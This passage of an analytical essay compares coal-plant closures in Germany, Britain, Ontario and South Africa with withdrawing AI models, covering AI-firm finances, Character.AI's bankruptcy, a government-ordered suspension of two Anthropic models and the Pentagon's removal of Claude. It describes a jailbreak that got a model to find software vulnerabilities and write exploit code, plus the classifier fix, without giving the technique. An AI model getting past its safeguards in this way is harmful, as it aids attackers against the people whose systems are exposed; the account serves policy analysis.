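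Compensation can also change how owners behave beforehand. If a company expects the state to buy it out, it has less reason to plan for closure and may keep a failing plant open to stay eligible. The hard-coal auctions reduced this problem because an owner that waited too long would get nothing. The lignite negotiations had no such deadline, and the state was negotiating with only two companies.

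The critics make a stronger case against the size of the payments than against the principle of paying. Germany probably overestimated how long its lignite plants would have kept running, but the plants are closing. Indonesia never settled its deal to close Cirebon-1, which is still open. A sensible scheme would pay verifiable costs in full, pay little for forecast profits, and offer less the longer the owner waits.

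### Who would lose if an AI model were withdrawn

AI developers have committed enormous sums on the assumption that people will keep using their models. Anthropic's finances are unusually visible because it began selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has agreed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. It owes much of that no matter how little customers use its models, but most customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

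Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the company's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026. The share sale left Anthropic with about $117 billion after fees. If its revenue stopped completely, that money would cover the commitments for

$117 billion ÷ $70.7 billion per year ≈ 1.7 years.

This rough guide leaves out wages and the cash Anthropic already had, and the annual payments may grow. But it suggests that the company could survive withdrawing a model for several months, while permanently losing its main products would probably ruin it.

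A regulator couldn't spread the loss from withdrawing an AI model over customers, as it can with a coal plant. Securitization works because people can't escape the charge on their electricity bills. AI customers charged for a withdrawn model would move to a competitor. Anthropic has been trying to sign customers to multi-year contracts they can't cancel, but in June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, little more than 2 percent of its minimum cloud commitments. Shareholders, lenders and taxpayers would bear nearly all the loss.

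Cloud companies and chipmakers would lose in more than one way. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, and Anthropic owes both money for computing. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers it loans to help pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Broadcom might lose a customer, a borrower and an investment. Zinner points out that suppliers have contractual rights over the financing they provide, though there is no evidence that they have used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

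#### Lenders and pension savers

The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than twice the 2025 amount and about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) also reports that the Bank estimates these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as long leases and guarantees, at more than $4 trillion.

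Much of the money comes through channels that outsiders find hard to follow. *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Daisy Wu, 2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, warned in June about AI funding through loosely regulated private lenders. *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) reports that insurance companies also lend to data centers, and that American regulators are examining whether the credit ratings on those loans are sound.

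The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress is now more likely to spread from one area to another. The Bank mainly had disappointing profits in mind, but it said the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. The sudden withdrawal of a leading model would give investors a good reason to do that.

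Ordinary savers also have a stake, partly through funds that buy every company in a stock index. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, explains that American retirement accounts will gradually acquire Anthropic shares this way. One of the largest S&P 500 index funds can't buy any before late 2027, according to FitzGerald (2026), in *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion*. But such funds already hold Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so many savers would lose money immediately if AI shares fell.

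A regulator weighing a withdrawal shouldn't count all these losses as losses to society, because if customers move to a competitor, its investors gain part of what the first company's investors lose. A financial crisis would add to society's losses by hurting people and businesses that had nothing to do with AI. Fear of a crisis could also make a government reluctant to act, even if the danger from the model were well established.

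Compensation would be hard to calculate. The market for leading AI models resembles German lignite more than German hard coal, because it has a few large companies and a competitive auction is unlikely. A government would have to negotiate over lost profits, and a ten-year forecast of AI revenue is even harder to check than the remaining life of a power plant. The LEAG review took almost five years, so a government that needed to act within days would have to agree on a method of payment beforehand or argue about the money afterward.

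### The servers can run something else

These figures may overstate the cost of withdrawing an AI system, because most of the money goes into equipment that can run a different model. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. That is about 2 percent of the $475 billion it has promised to spend on cloud capacity.

Suppose a company has invested $600 million, the same amount as in the coal example, with $60 million spent on training a model and $540 million on servers. If it has to withdraw the model but can put the servers to other work worth 90 percent as much, it loses

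$60 million + (10% × $540 million) = $114 million,

or less than a fifth of the investment.

The argument fails if all the leading models share the same flaw, or if a government bans advanced AI in general. Every company would then be looking for other uses for its servers at the same time, and the price of computing would collapse. If the servers kept only 20 percent of their value, the company would lose

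$60 million + (80% × $540 million) = $492 million.

The company's competitors and their lenders would be in the same position, so investors would resist most strongly when the danger was most widespread.

A long suspension can also waste equipment that works perfectly. If servers are useful for about five years before newer ones make them uncompetitive, leaving them idle for a year loses a fifth of their value, or $108 million in this example. The company must still make its debt payments during that year.

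### Character.AI nearly ran out of money

A service can also end because its owner can't afford to run it. Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters and companions, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Earlier that year it had settled lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers toward self-harm and suicide, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. State attorneys general say the company holds sensitive chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. If nobody had bought the service, its users might have lost their companions with little warning and no one responsible for helping them.

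Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which the investment firm Octave Advisors set up in November, won the auction for the Character.AI platform with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other value. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a license to some of the technology. The platform will continue to operate, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court is due to decide at a hearing on December 7 and 8 whether the sales go through (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*).

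Bankruptcy is therefore an unreliable way to shut down an unsafe system. The process is designed to raise money for creditors, and a working service with millions of users is usually worth more than one that has shut down. The new owner also gets the models for a fraction of what they cost to develop, so it can run them profitably on much less revenue than the developer needed. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale, but their stated concern was the privacy of children's data, which a buyer could address without changing how the chatbots behave.

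## Coal closures that were completed, and what made them possible

Some governments have given up coal power and not gone back. Britain stopped burning coal for electricity on September 30, 2024, and the Canadian province of Ontario did so in 2014. South Africa closed its Komati plant in 2022, but handled the closure so badly that opponents of later closures still cite it.

### Britain was almost rid of coal before its deadline

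In 2015 Amber Rudd, then Britain's energy secretary, announced that the country would stop using coal power by 2025. Coal's share of electricity had already fallen from nearly 40 percent in 2012 to 22 percent, according to Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*. It dropped to 9 percent in 2016 and 1.8 percent in 2020. By 2021, when the government moved the deadline up to October 2024, there was little coal power left to replace. The last plant was Ratcliffe-on-Soar, a 2 GW station run by the German utility Uniper, according to Argus Media's *UK's last coal-fired power plant Ratcliffe shuts* (2024).

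Carbon Brief counts the 2015 announcement among the main causes of the exit, because it gave owners ten years' notice not to invest in their coal plants and the rest of the industry time to prepare. That is plausible for the last few plants, but the announcement can't have caused the earlier fall, and other measures caused most of the exit.

European air pollution rules let coal plant owners either fit expensive pollution controls or run for a limited number of hours and close by the end of 2015. Many British plants were old, so their owners chose to close them. Vote Earth Now's *Consigned to history* credits these rules with removing 8 GW of coal capacity.

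The carbon price reduced how much the remaining plants ran. From 2013 Britain charged power companies a top-up on the European carbon price, which had reached £18 per metric ton by 2016. A coal plant emits about 0.9 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a modern gas plant about 0.4, so the top-up added

0.9 × £18 = £16.20

to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal, and

0.4 × £18 = £7.20

to one from gas. That shifted the comparison by £9 in favor of gas. Because the cheapest plants generally run first, coal plants lost sales without anyone ordering them to close.

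The tax worked quickly because the gas plants already existed. Newly privatized companies had built them in the 1990s, when gas generation rose from almost nothing to nearly 150 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million megawatt-hours) a year. Renewable power then grew from about 50 TWh in 2013 to 110 TWh in 2018, helped by government contracts that guaranteed developers a price. Electricity use was also falling because lights and appliances had become more efficient and some heavy industry had left. By 2018 it was about 100 TWh below its earlier trend, roughly the amount that all of Britain's coal plants had generated in 2000.

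#### Paying coal plants to stand by

Capacity payments worked partly against the exit. Britain holds auctions in which power plants win a yearly payment for promising to be available when supplies are tight, and coal plants could bid. The first main auction, in December 2014, set a price of £19.40 per kilowatt a year. A 500 MW coal unit with a contract for its full capacity would therefore earn

500,000 × £19.40 = £9.7 million a year,

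on top of what it made from selling power. The payments made blackouts less likely during the change, but they also gave some owners a reason to close later.

In 2022, when Russia cut gas supplies to Europe, the grid operator signed contracts with EDF, Drax and Uniper to hold five coal units in reserve over the winter, some of which had been about to close. These units stayed out of the ordinary market and could run only if the operator called on them. Two of them, at West Burton, supplied power during a cold spell in March 2023. Drax and EDF closed their units that month and declined to keep them on standby for a second winter. The arrangement resembled the one at Yorktown, Virginia, where two coal units ran only when the regional grid operator had used up its other options.

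#### Who had already paid

Few people in Britain had much to lose from the final closures. The country had built no new coal plant since 1986, so owners had little investment left to recover. It nearly built one at Kingsnorth in Kent, which the local council approved in 2008, but protesters fought the plan and the developer cancelled it in 2010. Owners of the new coal plants that opened in the United States and Germany around that time had decades of expected income to protect.

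Britain also had few miners left. Coal mining employed more than 700,000 people in the 1950s but fewer than 50,000 by 1990, after mine closures that set off a bitter strike in 1984. Many former mining towns are still poor. Britain could close its last coal plants without buying out the owners partly because miners had borne much of the hardship of leaving coal thirty years earlier.

### Ontario finished seven years late

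Ontario's heavy use of coal began as a temporary measure. In 1997 the publicly owned utility, Ontario Hydro, took seven of its nineteen working nuclear reactors out of service for repairs and used its coal plants to fill the gap. According to Winfield and Saherwala's *Phasing-Out Coal-Fired Electricity in Ontario* (2021), coal generation rose from 16.7 TWh in 1995 to 41.4 TWh in 2000. Plants that the utility had planned to hold mostly in reserve were soon supplying a quarter of the province's electricity.

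The coal plants also made Ontario's summer smog worse. Doctors, nurses, unions and city governments joined a campaign called the Ontario Clean Air Alliance, and by the October 2003 election all three main parties had promised to end coal power. The Liberals, who promised to do it by 2007, defeated the governing Conservatives, who had proposed 2015.

The Lakeview plant, near Toronto, stopped burning coal by April 30, 2005, as a 2001 regulation required. The government had also promised to close the other four plants by the end of 2007, but it hadn't yet arranged enough power to replace them.

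The first postponement was for Nanticoke, a plant of about 4,000 MW on Lake Erie. According to NS Energy, the government moved its closure to early 2009 to allow time to build new capacity and improve the power lines. In 2006 the energy minister, Donna Cansfield, called 2009 a goal rather than a deadline. Electricity Forum's *Ontario coal plants may run longer* reports that the prepared text of her speech to a legislative committee included a line saying the date "will not change," with "not" underlined, and that she skipped it. She told the committee that no plant would close until enough new generation was running. That June the government instructed its planners to replace coal as soon as was practical while keeping the system reliable, but gave no year.

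Ontario set a firm date again in August 2007, just before the next election, with a regulation that required the four plants to stop using coal by the end of 2014, and they met that deadline. Circle of Blue's *In Ending Coal-Fired Electricity, Ontario Cuts Water Use and Climate-Changing Gases* later quoted Garry McKeever, an energy ministry official, on why the province had missed the 2007 date. He said that communities had worried about jobs, that industries had worried about having enough power, and that "it takes time to build replacement generation."

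#### What replaced the coal

Ontario added 5,500 MW of gas capacity between 2004 and 2012. Six nuclear reactors returned to service between 2003 and 2012, though the repairs ran well over budget and behind schedule. Wind and solar grew from almost nothing in 2005 to nearly 5,000 MW by the end of 2018, but some of that capacity came online after the last coal plant closed.

Ontario's annual demand for power also fell, from 157 TWh in 2005 to 139.8 TWh in 2014. The drop equals nearly half of what the coal plants had generated in 2001. Winfield and Saherwala attribute most of it to a shift away from heavy industry, with some help from conservation programs. Nobody in 2003 could have counted on the drop or planned for the 2008 financial crisis, which cost the province nearly 250,000 jobs.

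Some of the replacements for coal also met opposition. Residents of Oakville and Mississauga fought two of the planned gas plants, and the government cancelled both before the 2011 election, after it had signed the contracts. The cancellations cost close to 600 million Canadian dollars.

The Ontario Clean Air Alliance thought the 2014 deadline was later than necessary. According to Electricity Forum's *Early Coal Plant Phase-out Can be Achieved*, it calculated that Ontario could finish in 2010 if it stopped exporting coal power and ran its new gas plants more, which would raise electricity rates by 3.3 percent. It said this would save more than 3,000 lives. The alliance was a campaign group, so its figures call for some caution, but the grid operator was also fairly confident by 2009, when it counted about 10,000 MW of new generation and demand reduction in service or planned, as Electricity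 Forum's *Ontario on track for coal-free power* reports. The government shut four units in 2010 but kept the 2014 deadline. A deadline that allows enough time to build replacements can also let the old plants run after those replacements are ready.

#### Who paid in Ontario

Ontario owned its coal plants through its public power company, so it could order them closed and write off their remaining value. No private shareholder could sue or ask for payment. Alberta didn't have this option because private utilities owned its coal plants, and the province compensated those companies out of carbon pricing revenue.

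The price customers paid per kilowatt-hour of electricity more than doubled between the early 2000s and 2018 as the province rebuilt its power system, and anger about the increase helped bring down the Liberal government in 2018. Winfield and Saherwala consider it virtually impossible to separate the cost of closing the coal plants from the other costs of rebuilding the system, because most of the plants were near the end of their lives and would have needed rebuilding or replacing anyway. By 2020, nuclear power accounted for more than half of the charge that recovers the system's capital costs.

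Critics also questioned the benefits. A 2017 report from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the closures had done little for air quality in Toronto, Hamilton and Ottawa, and a co-author called Ontario's example a warning to the federal government (Mining Weekly, *Ontario's costly coal phase-out had little effect on reducing air pollution*). Smog advisories fell from 53 days in 2005 to almost none after 2013, but other sources of pollution may have declined too. Still, the new Conservative government, which had campaigned against high power prices, did not try to bring coal back. Between 2018 and 2020 the owner demolished Nanticoke and Lambton, the two largest of the four plants covered by the 2014 deadline.

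### Komati closed before anyone had built what came next

Komati, in South Africa's coal-mining province of Mpumalanga, opened in 1961 and had nine units. The state utility, Eskom, mothballed it in the late 1980s, brought it back when demand grew, and then shut the units one by one from 2018. The last unit, which was producing only 121 MW, stopped in October 2022.

South Africa's president asked the Presidential Climate Commission, which advises the government, to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Early Lessons and Recommendations from Komati's Decommissioning and Repurposing Project* (2023) found that Eskom had closed Komati mainly because it was old and expensive to run. The national electricity plan of 2019 had scheduled the closure for 2019 or 2020, so Eskom had years to prepare. Yet it opened formal talks with workers and unions about their options only in May 2022, five months before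 the plant closed. Many residents did not see the study of how the closure would affect them until November, a month after the plant had closed.

The money also came late. The World Bank approved a $497 million package in November 2022, and the agreements took effect the following July. About $416 million was for solar, wind, batteries and equipment to stabilize the grid. Another $47.5 million, a little under 10 percent of the package, was for workers and the community. The World Bank (2022) promised a transition plan written with staff and unions, and economic opportunities expected to benefit about 15,000 people.

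Eskom says that none of its permanent employees lost their jobs because of the closure, but most of the people who had worked at the plant were not permanent Eskom employees. In 2017 the plant had about 375 permanent staff, 400 employees of an Eskom subsidiary and 527 contract workers. By the time the final unit stopped, it had 236 permanent staff and 534 others, so more than 500 jobs had already gone. The remaining contract workers had no guarantee of another job.

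Komati was supposed to produce solar power by mid-2024 and wind power by late 2025. In June 2025 the solar and battery projects were still under development (Creamer, 2025, *Eskom reports progress on 5 GW repowering pipeline*). According to PressPortal's *South Africa electricity committee scrutinizes Komati power station decommissioning progress* (2026), members of parliament who visited on November 21, 2026, complained again about slow progress, and Eskom's managers conceded that Komati had not been an ideal model. Three years earlier, Eskom had told the Presidential Climate Commission that it could have built the renewable projects while the coal units were still running.

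#### How Komati became an argument against closing plants

South Africa had its worst power cuts on record in 2023. That July the electricity minister, Kgosientsho Ramokgopa, said he would restart the closed Komati coal plant if he had his way. According to Energy Connects' *South African Electricity Minister Attacks Climate Finance Pact*, he called it the best-performing station at the time it closed and said the country had removed 1,000 MW in return for 217 MW of alternative energy. He also said those 1,000 MW would have reduced the rolling power cuts by one stage.

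The last unit had supplied about an eighth of that. A more generous calculation would count all nine units. Eskom gave their total capacity as 904 MW and the station's performance in 2018 as 56.8 percent, in TimesLIVE's *If I had my way we'd go and restart Komati* (2023). If they had kept working at that level, Komati would have supplied about

904 × 0.568 ≈ 513 MW,

or half a stage. But Eskom said that restarting the plant would take a complete overhaul that it couldn't afford. It had moved spare parts to other stations as the units closed. On paper the units were in "reserve storage," but they were of no use as a reserve.

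In 2024 Eskom decided to run three other old stations, Camden, Grootvlei and Hendrina, until 2030 instead of closing them between 2023 and 2027. Ramokgopa said it would be illogical to close plants during a shortage (Creamer, *Eskom board approves plan to operate Camden, Grootvlei and Hendrina to 2030*, 2024). The commission's director, Crispian Olver, accepted the delay for a different reason. He told Business Day that the sequence at Komati had been "totally back to front," and that consulting people and building the replacements first would have delayed the other closures by four to five years anyway (*Ramaphosa's climate advisers not surprised by delayed shutdown of coal power stations*, 2024).

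Olver's point is sound but easy to abuse. Eskom runs the old plants and is also responsible for many of the projects meant to replace them. If it can't close a plant until the replacement works, its own delays become a reason to keep burning coal. In November 2026, union representatives asked parliament to go further and stop Eskom from closing any other station until Komati's projects were fully running and had produced visible economic results. Under that rule, a late solar farm at Komati would delay closures across the country.

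By 2025 Eskom had entirely separated its clean energy plans from its closure schedule, according to the Parliament of South Africa's *Committee on Electricity Warns Against Job Losses* (2025). Its chief executive, Dan Marokane, argued in July 2026 that a closure timetable without secured replacements was a "timetable to a supply crunch" (Creamer, *Eskom flags further coal-closure delays ahead of official update*, 2026). He may be right about the risk, but as of April 2026 Komati was still the only coal station South Africa had retired, according to Oxpeckers' *Locked into coal*.

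### The three closures compared

| | Britain | Ontario | Komati |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute ready beforehand | Yes: gas plants, then wind | Not by 2007, but by 2014 | No |
| Losing parties paid | No buyout of owners; some coal plants earned capacity payments | The province absorbed the loss as owner | Permanent staff kept jobs; many contract workers didn't |
| Date in law | Government target, backed by binding pollution rules | Regulation from 2007 | Date in the national plan, later moved |
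| Support across parties | Broad | All three main parties | Ministers attacked the closure afterward |
| Reserve kept during the change | Five coal units in winter 2022–23 | Remaining coal units, closed in stages | None that could run |
| Electricity supply at the time | Demand falling | Demand falling | Severe shortage |

Britain and Ontario look alike in most of these rows, so it is hard to tell which factors mattered. Politicians may have agreed because the substitutes were ready, or companies may have built the substitutes because politicians agreed. Falling demand could also have been a major cause of the closures in both places. Three cases can't separate these causes, especially since they were chosen because the plants closed. The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan is still open, even though it had a substitute, an approved settlement and a firm closing date.

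*Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019) compared governments that had joined an alliance pledged to give up coal power with those that hadn't. The members used and mined less coal, had older plants, were richer, and had more transparent and independent governments. This suggests that countries promise to leave coal when leaving costs little and they can afford it. The comparison covers promises rather than closures, though, and Ontario's first promise meant little until the province had built the means to keep it.

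Compensation seems to matter more when the people and companies that lose from a closure are still powerful. *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out but expensive if extended to major emitters* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2024) found that more than half the countries with phase-out pledges planned to compensate companies, regions or workers, and that the sums were larger where the targets were more ambitious. Germany, which paid its lignite companies billions, fits that pattern. Britain had less need to pay because its plants were old and most of its miners had already lost their jobs.

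The most useful lesson for AI is to build the substitute and move people onto it while the old system is still running, so that the final withdrawal affects few of them. A hospital could do this by sending a growing share of its work to a second model or back to its staff, and a regulator could encourage it by making a suspect model more expensive to use, as the carbon price did with coal. Keeping the old system in reserve is less suitable for AI, because a coal unit brought back for one cold day does one day's damage, while an unsafe model might do serious harm within hours. A regulator also can't expect demand for AI to fall, as demand for electricity did in Britain and Ontario. Both places took more than a decade after the first serious measures to close their last coal plant, which would be far too slow for a model already found to be dangerous.

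## What happened when AI models and other software were withdrawn

Ontario took eleven years to phase out coal power. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most capable AI models within five hours of receiving an order from the US government. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Anthropic's models from its classified systems that same year. Britain's Post Office was still running its Horizon accounting software more than five years after a court found it unreliable. The speed of these withdrawals depended mainly on how much work people had built around each system and who could switch it off, and had little to do with how dangerous the system was.

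### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in one evening

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards meant to block requests that could help an attacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations to use in defending computer systems.

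That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards) and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, Thursday, June 11.

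On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 p.m. According to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the US government had apparently never before made a company withdraw an AI product it was selling.

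The order was an export control that barred foreign nationals from using the models without the government's approval. It didn't require Anthropic to cut off its American customers. US officials count giving a foreigner access as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order took effect immediately, so the company cut off everyone. Blocking particular users is one of the milder responses in O'Brien and colleagues' plan for dangerous models, but Anthropic couldn't use it here because it had never built a way to tell these users apart.

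#### Why customers could cope

Customers had almost no warning, whereas Anthropic normally gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. But the suspension was probably easy for most of them to handle, because they could go back to whatever model they had used before. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, and so did its competitors' models. Fable 5 was also only three days old. Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people," but few of them can have built much on it by then, and some Amazon employees complained that they had never had a chance to try it.

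The same order would have done far more damage after a year. In Kim's study of public software projects, the typical developer replaced a retired model 39 days after it shut down, about twice the length of this suspension.

#### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Both sides accepted that the bypass worked, but they disagreed about how much it would help an attacker. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials said this unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. They felt they had "proof" of a national security problem and resorted to export controls only after pleading with the company for hours, according to a summary of Politico's account by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities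 and said it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. These included Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited the flaw. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have, and removing Fable 5 did little to make the public safer. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other researchers could easily check it. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

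The government's worry makes more sense if it was about the next jailbreak. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 would have been a tool that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for the general public, and testers had found a gap in those safeguards within days of the launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unblock a wide range of harmful behavior, in thousands of hours of testing, but Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will. A cautious official could reasonably have wanted the first gap closed before millions of people started looking for another.

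The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. It had also given Mythos access to about 50 organizations beyond the 111 the government had approved, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A company on better terms with the administration might have had more than 90 minutes.

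#### A weak legal basis was enough

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that Congress never intended for publicly available AI systems, especially ones that people use only over the internet. Anthropic complied anyway, since refusing could have meant criminal and civil penalties. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe AI releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

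A government can therefore get an AI system withdrawn very quickly on doubtful authority, as long as the company would rather comply than risk prosecution. The Energy Department's first emergency order for the J.H. Campbell coal plant worked similarly. Anthropic's models were available again long before a court could have ruled on the order against them.

#### The terms of return

Access returned in stages, in a small example of ranking uses by importance. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after it went offline. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because its users were few, known to the government and working on defense.

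Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifier blocks. The classifier also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, so customers got back a slightly less useful model. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

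The dispute was harder to settle because nobody had agreed on how bad a jailbreak must be before a company or government should act. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things: how much it helps an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first. The companies drafting the scale all sell or host AI models, so they have an interest in keeping scores low, and a regulator would want to set its own threshold.

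Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to Anthropic, which had filed to list its shares on the stock market. The controls lasted less than three weeks, too short a time to test that claim.

### The Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude

The US military had built much more around Claude. Anthropic announced a $200 million defense contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to Air Force Times. Staff used it to search large data sets, and programmers used its coding tool, Claude Code. The software company Palantir had used Claude Code to build prompts and automated workflows for the Maven Smart System, which helps the military analyze intelligence and choose targets.

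The Pentagon then asked for a new contract that would let it use the models for "any lawful purpose." Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides couldn't agree, and on February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to move its work to another provider and wrote, "This decision is final," according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). On March 3 he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also barred defense contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. According to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026), the government more typically applies that label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments.

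The Pentagon was objecting to the limits that Anthropic wanted to put on Claude, and nobody had found the model unsafe. The case is good evidence of how hard it is to remove a model from a large organization, but the staff might have moved faster if they had believed the model was dangerous.

#### Users who waited for a reversal

*Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes how the Pentagon's leaders had only recently realized that Claude had become indispensable and that they could lose access to it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, nevertheless predicted minimal disruption because the department was already adopting other AI systems, MeriTalk reported.

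People closer to the work disagreed. Contractors and staff told Air Force Times that Claude was better than the alternatives and that removing it was wasteful. Some were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six months were up. Officials and contractors also debated whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

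Waiting was a sensible bet for anyone who doubted that the decision was final. Suppose that rebuilding a workflow for another model takes 100 hours, and that there is a 40 percent chance of a reversal. Waiting then saves an average of

40% × 100 = 40 hours.

The other 60 percent of the time, the order stands and the work is late. Waiting is still worthwhile unless being late causes more trouble than

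40 ÷ 60% ≈ 67 hours

of extra work. If the chance of a reversal is only 5 percent, that limit falls to about 5 hours, and nearly everyone should start at once. The figures are invented, but they show why an official's credibility can matter more than the date itself. Hegseth set a firm date, and many of his own staff treated it as a soft one. They had some grounds for doing so, since Scientific American reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was trying to revive the talks.

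#### What staff did without Claude

Some people went back to doing the work by hand. One official told Air Force Times that staff were using tools such as Microsoft Excel for some tasks Claude had handled, including searching large datasets. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built to sift through data, because the agents didn't carry over to another company's model.

Civilian agencies had similar trouble. The State Department switched its internal chatbot from Claude to one of OpenAI's GPT models, and an internal document said that the chatbot's information then went only as far as May 2024, according to TechRadar. The department had replaced the model within days, but the new one was worse for questions about recent events, because its answers would have been almost two years out of date.

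The military kept using Claude for its most urgent work for longer. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). So the Pentagon was fighting with the help of a product it had officially declared a security risk. Moving the most urgent work last was probably the safest order, but if Claude had been dangerous, the most sensitive operations would have depended on it the longest.

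#### Contracts came quickly and working systems didn't

The Pentagon found another supplier within hours of Hegseth's order, when OpenAI announced a deal for classified military work, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). OpenAI later had to amend its agreements, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that he shouldn't have rushed. By May 1 the Pentagon was expanding its classified AI work with eight companies, none of them Anthropic. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner."

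But a signed contract didn't make a new model ready to use. The military has to certify a system before it can run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who runs the defense contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven.

On September 10, about a week after the six months ran out, Michael said that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It had taken 191 days from the March designation to move nine-tenths of the work. At that average pace the last tenth would take another

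191 ÷ 9 ≈ 21 days,

which is close to Michael's forecast. The BBC reported the end of the removal on October 5, just over a month past the deadline.

Officials' accounts of when Claude left Maven are hard to reconcile. On March 17, Stanley said the Pentagon couldn't begin replacing the tools in its Iran operations for over a month. Three days later, a Marine Corps colonel told Janes, a defense publication, that the Marines would not be using Claude in Maven. In September, Michael said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" but gave no date. The colonel may have been describing a policy for one service rather than a finished change. If so, Claude could have left the rest of Maven at any time between late April and the summer.

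#### Did the substitutes work as well?

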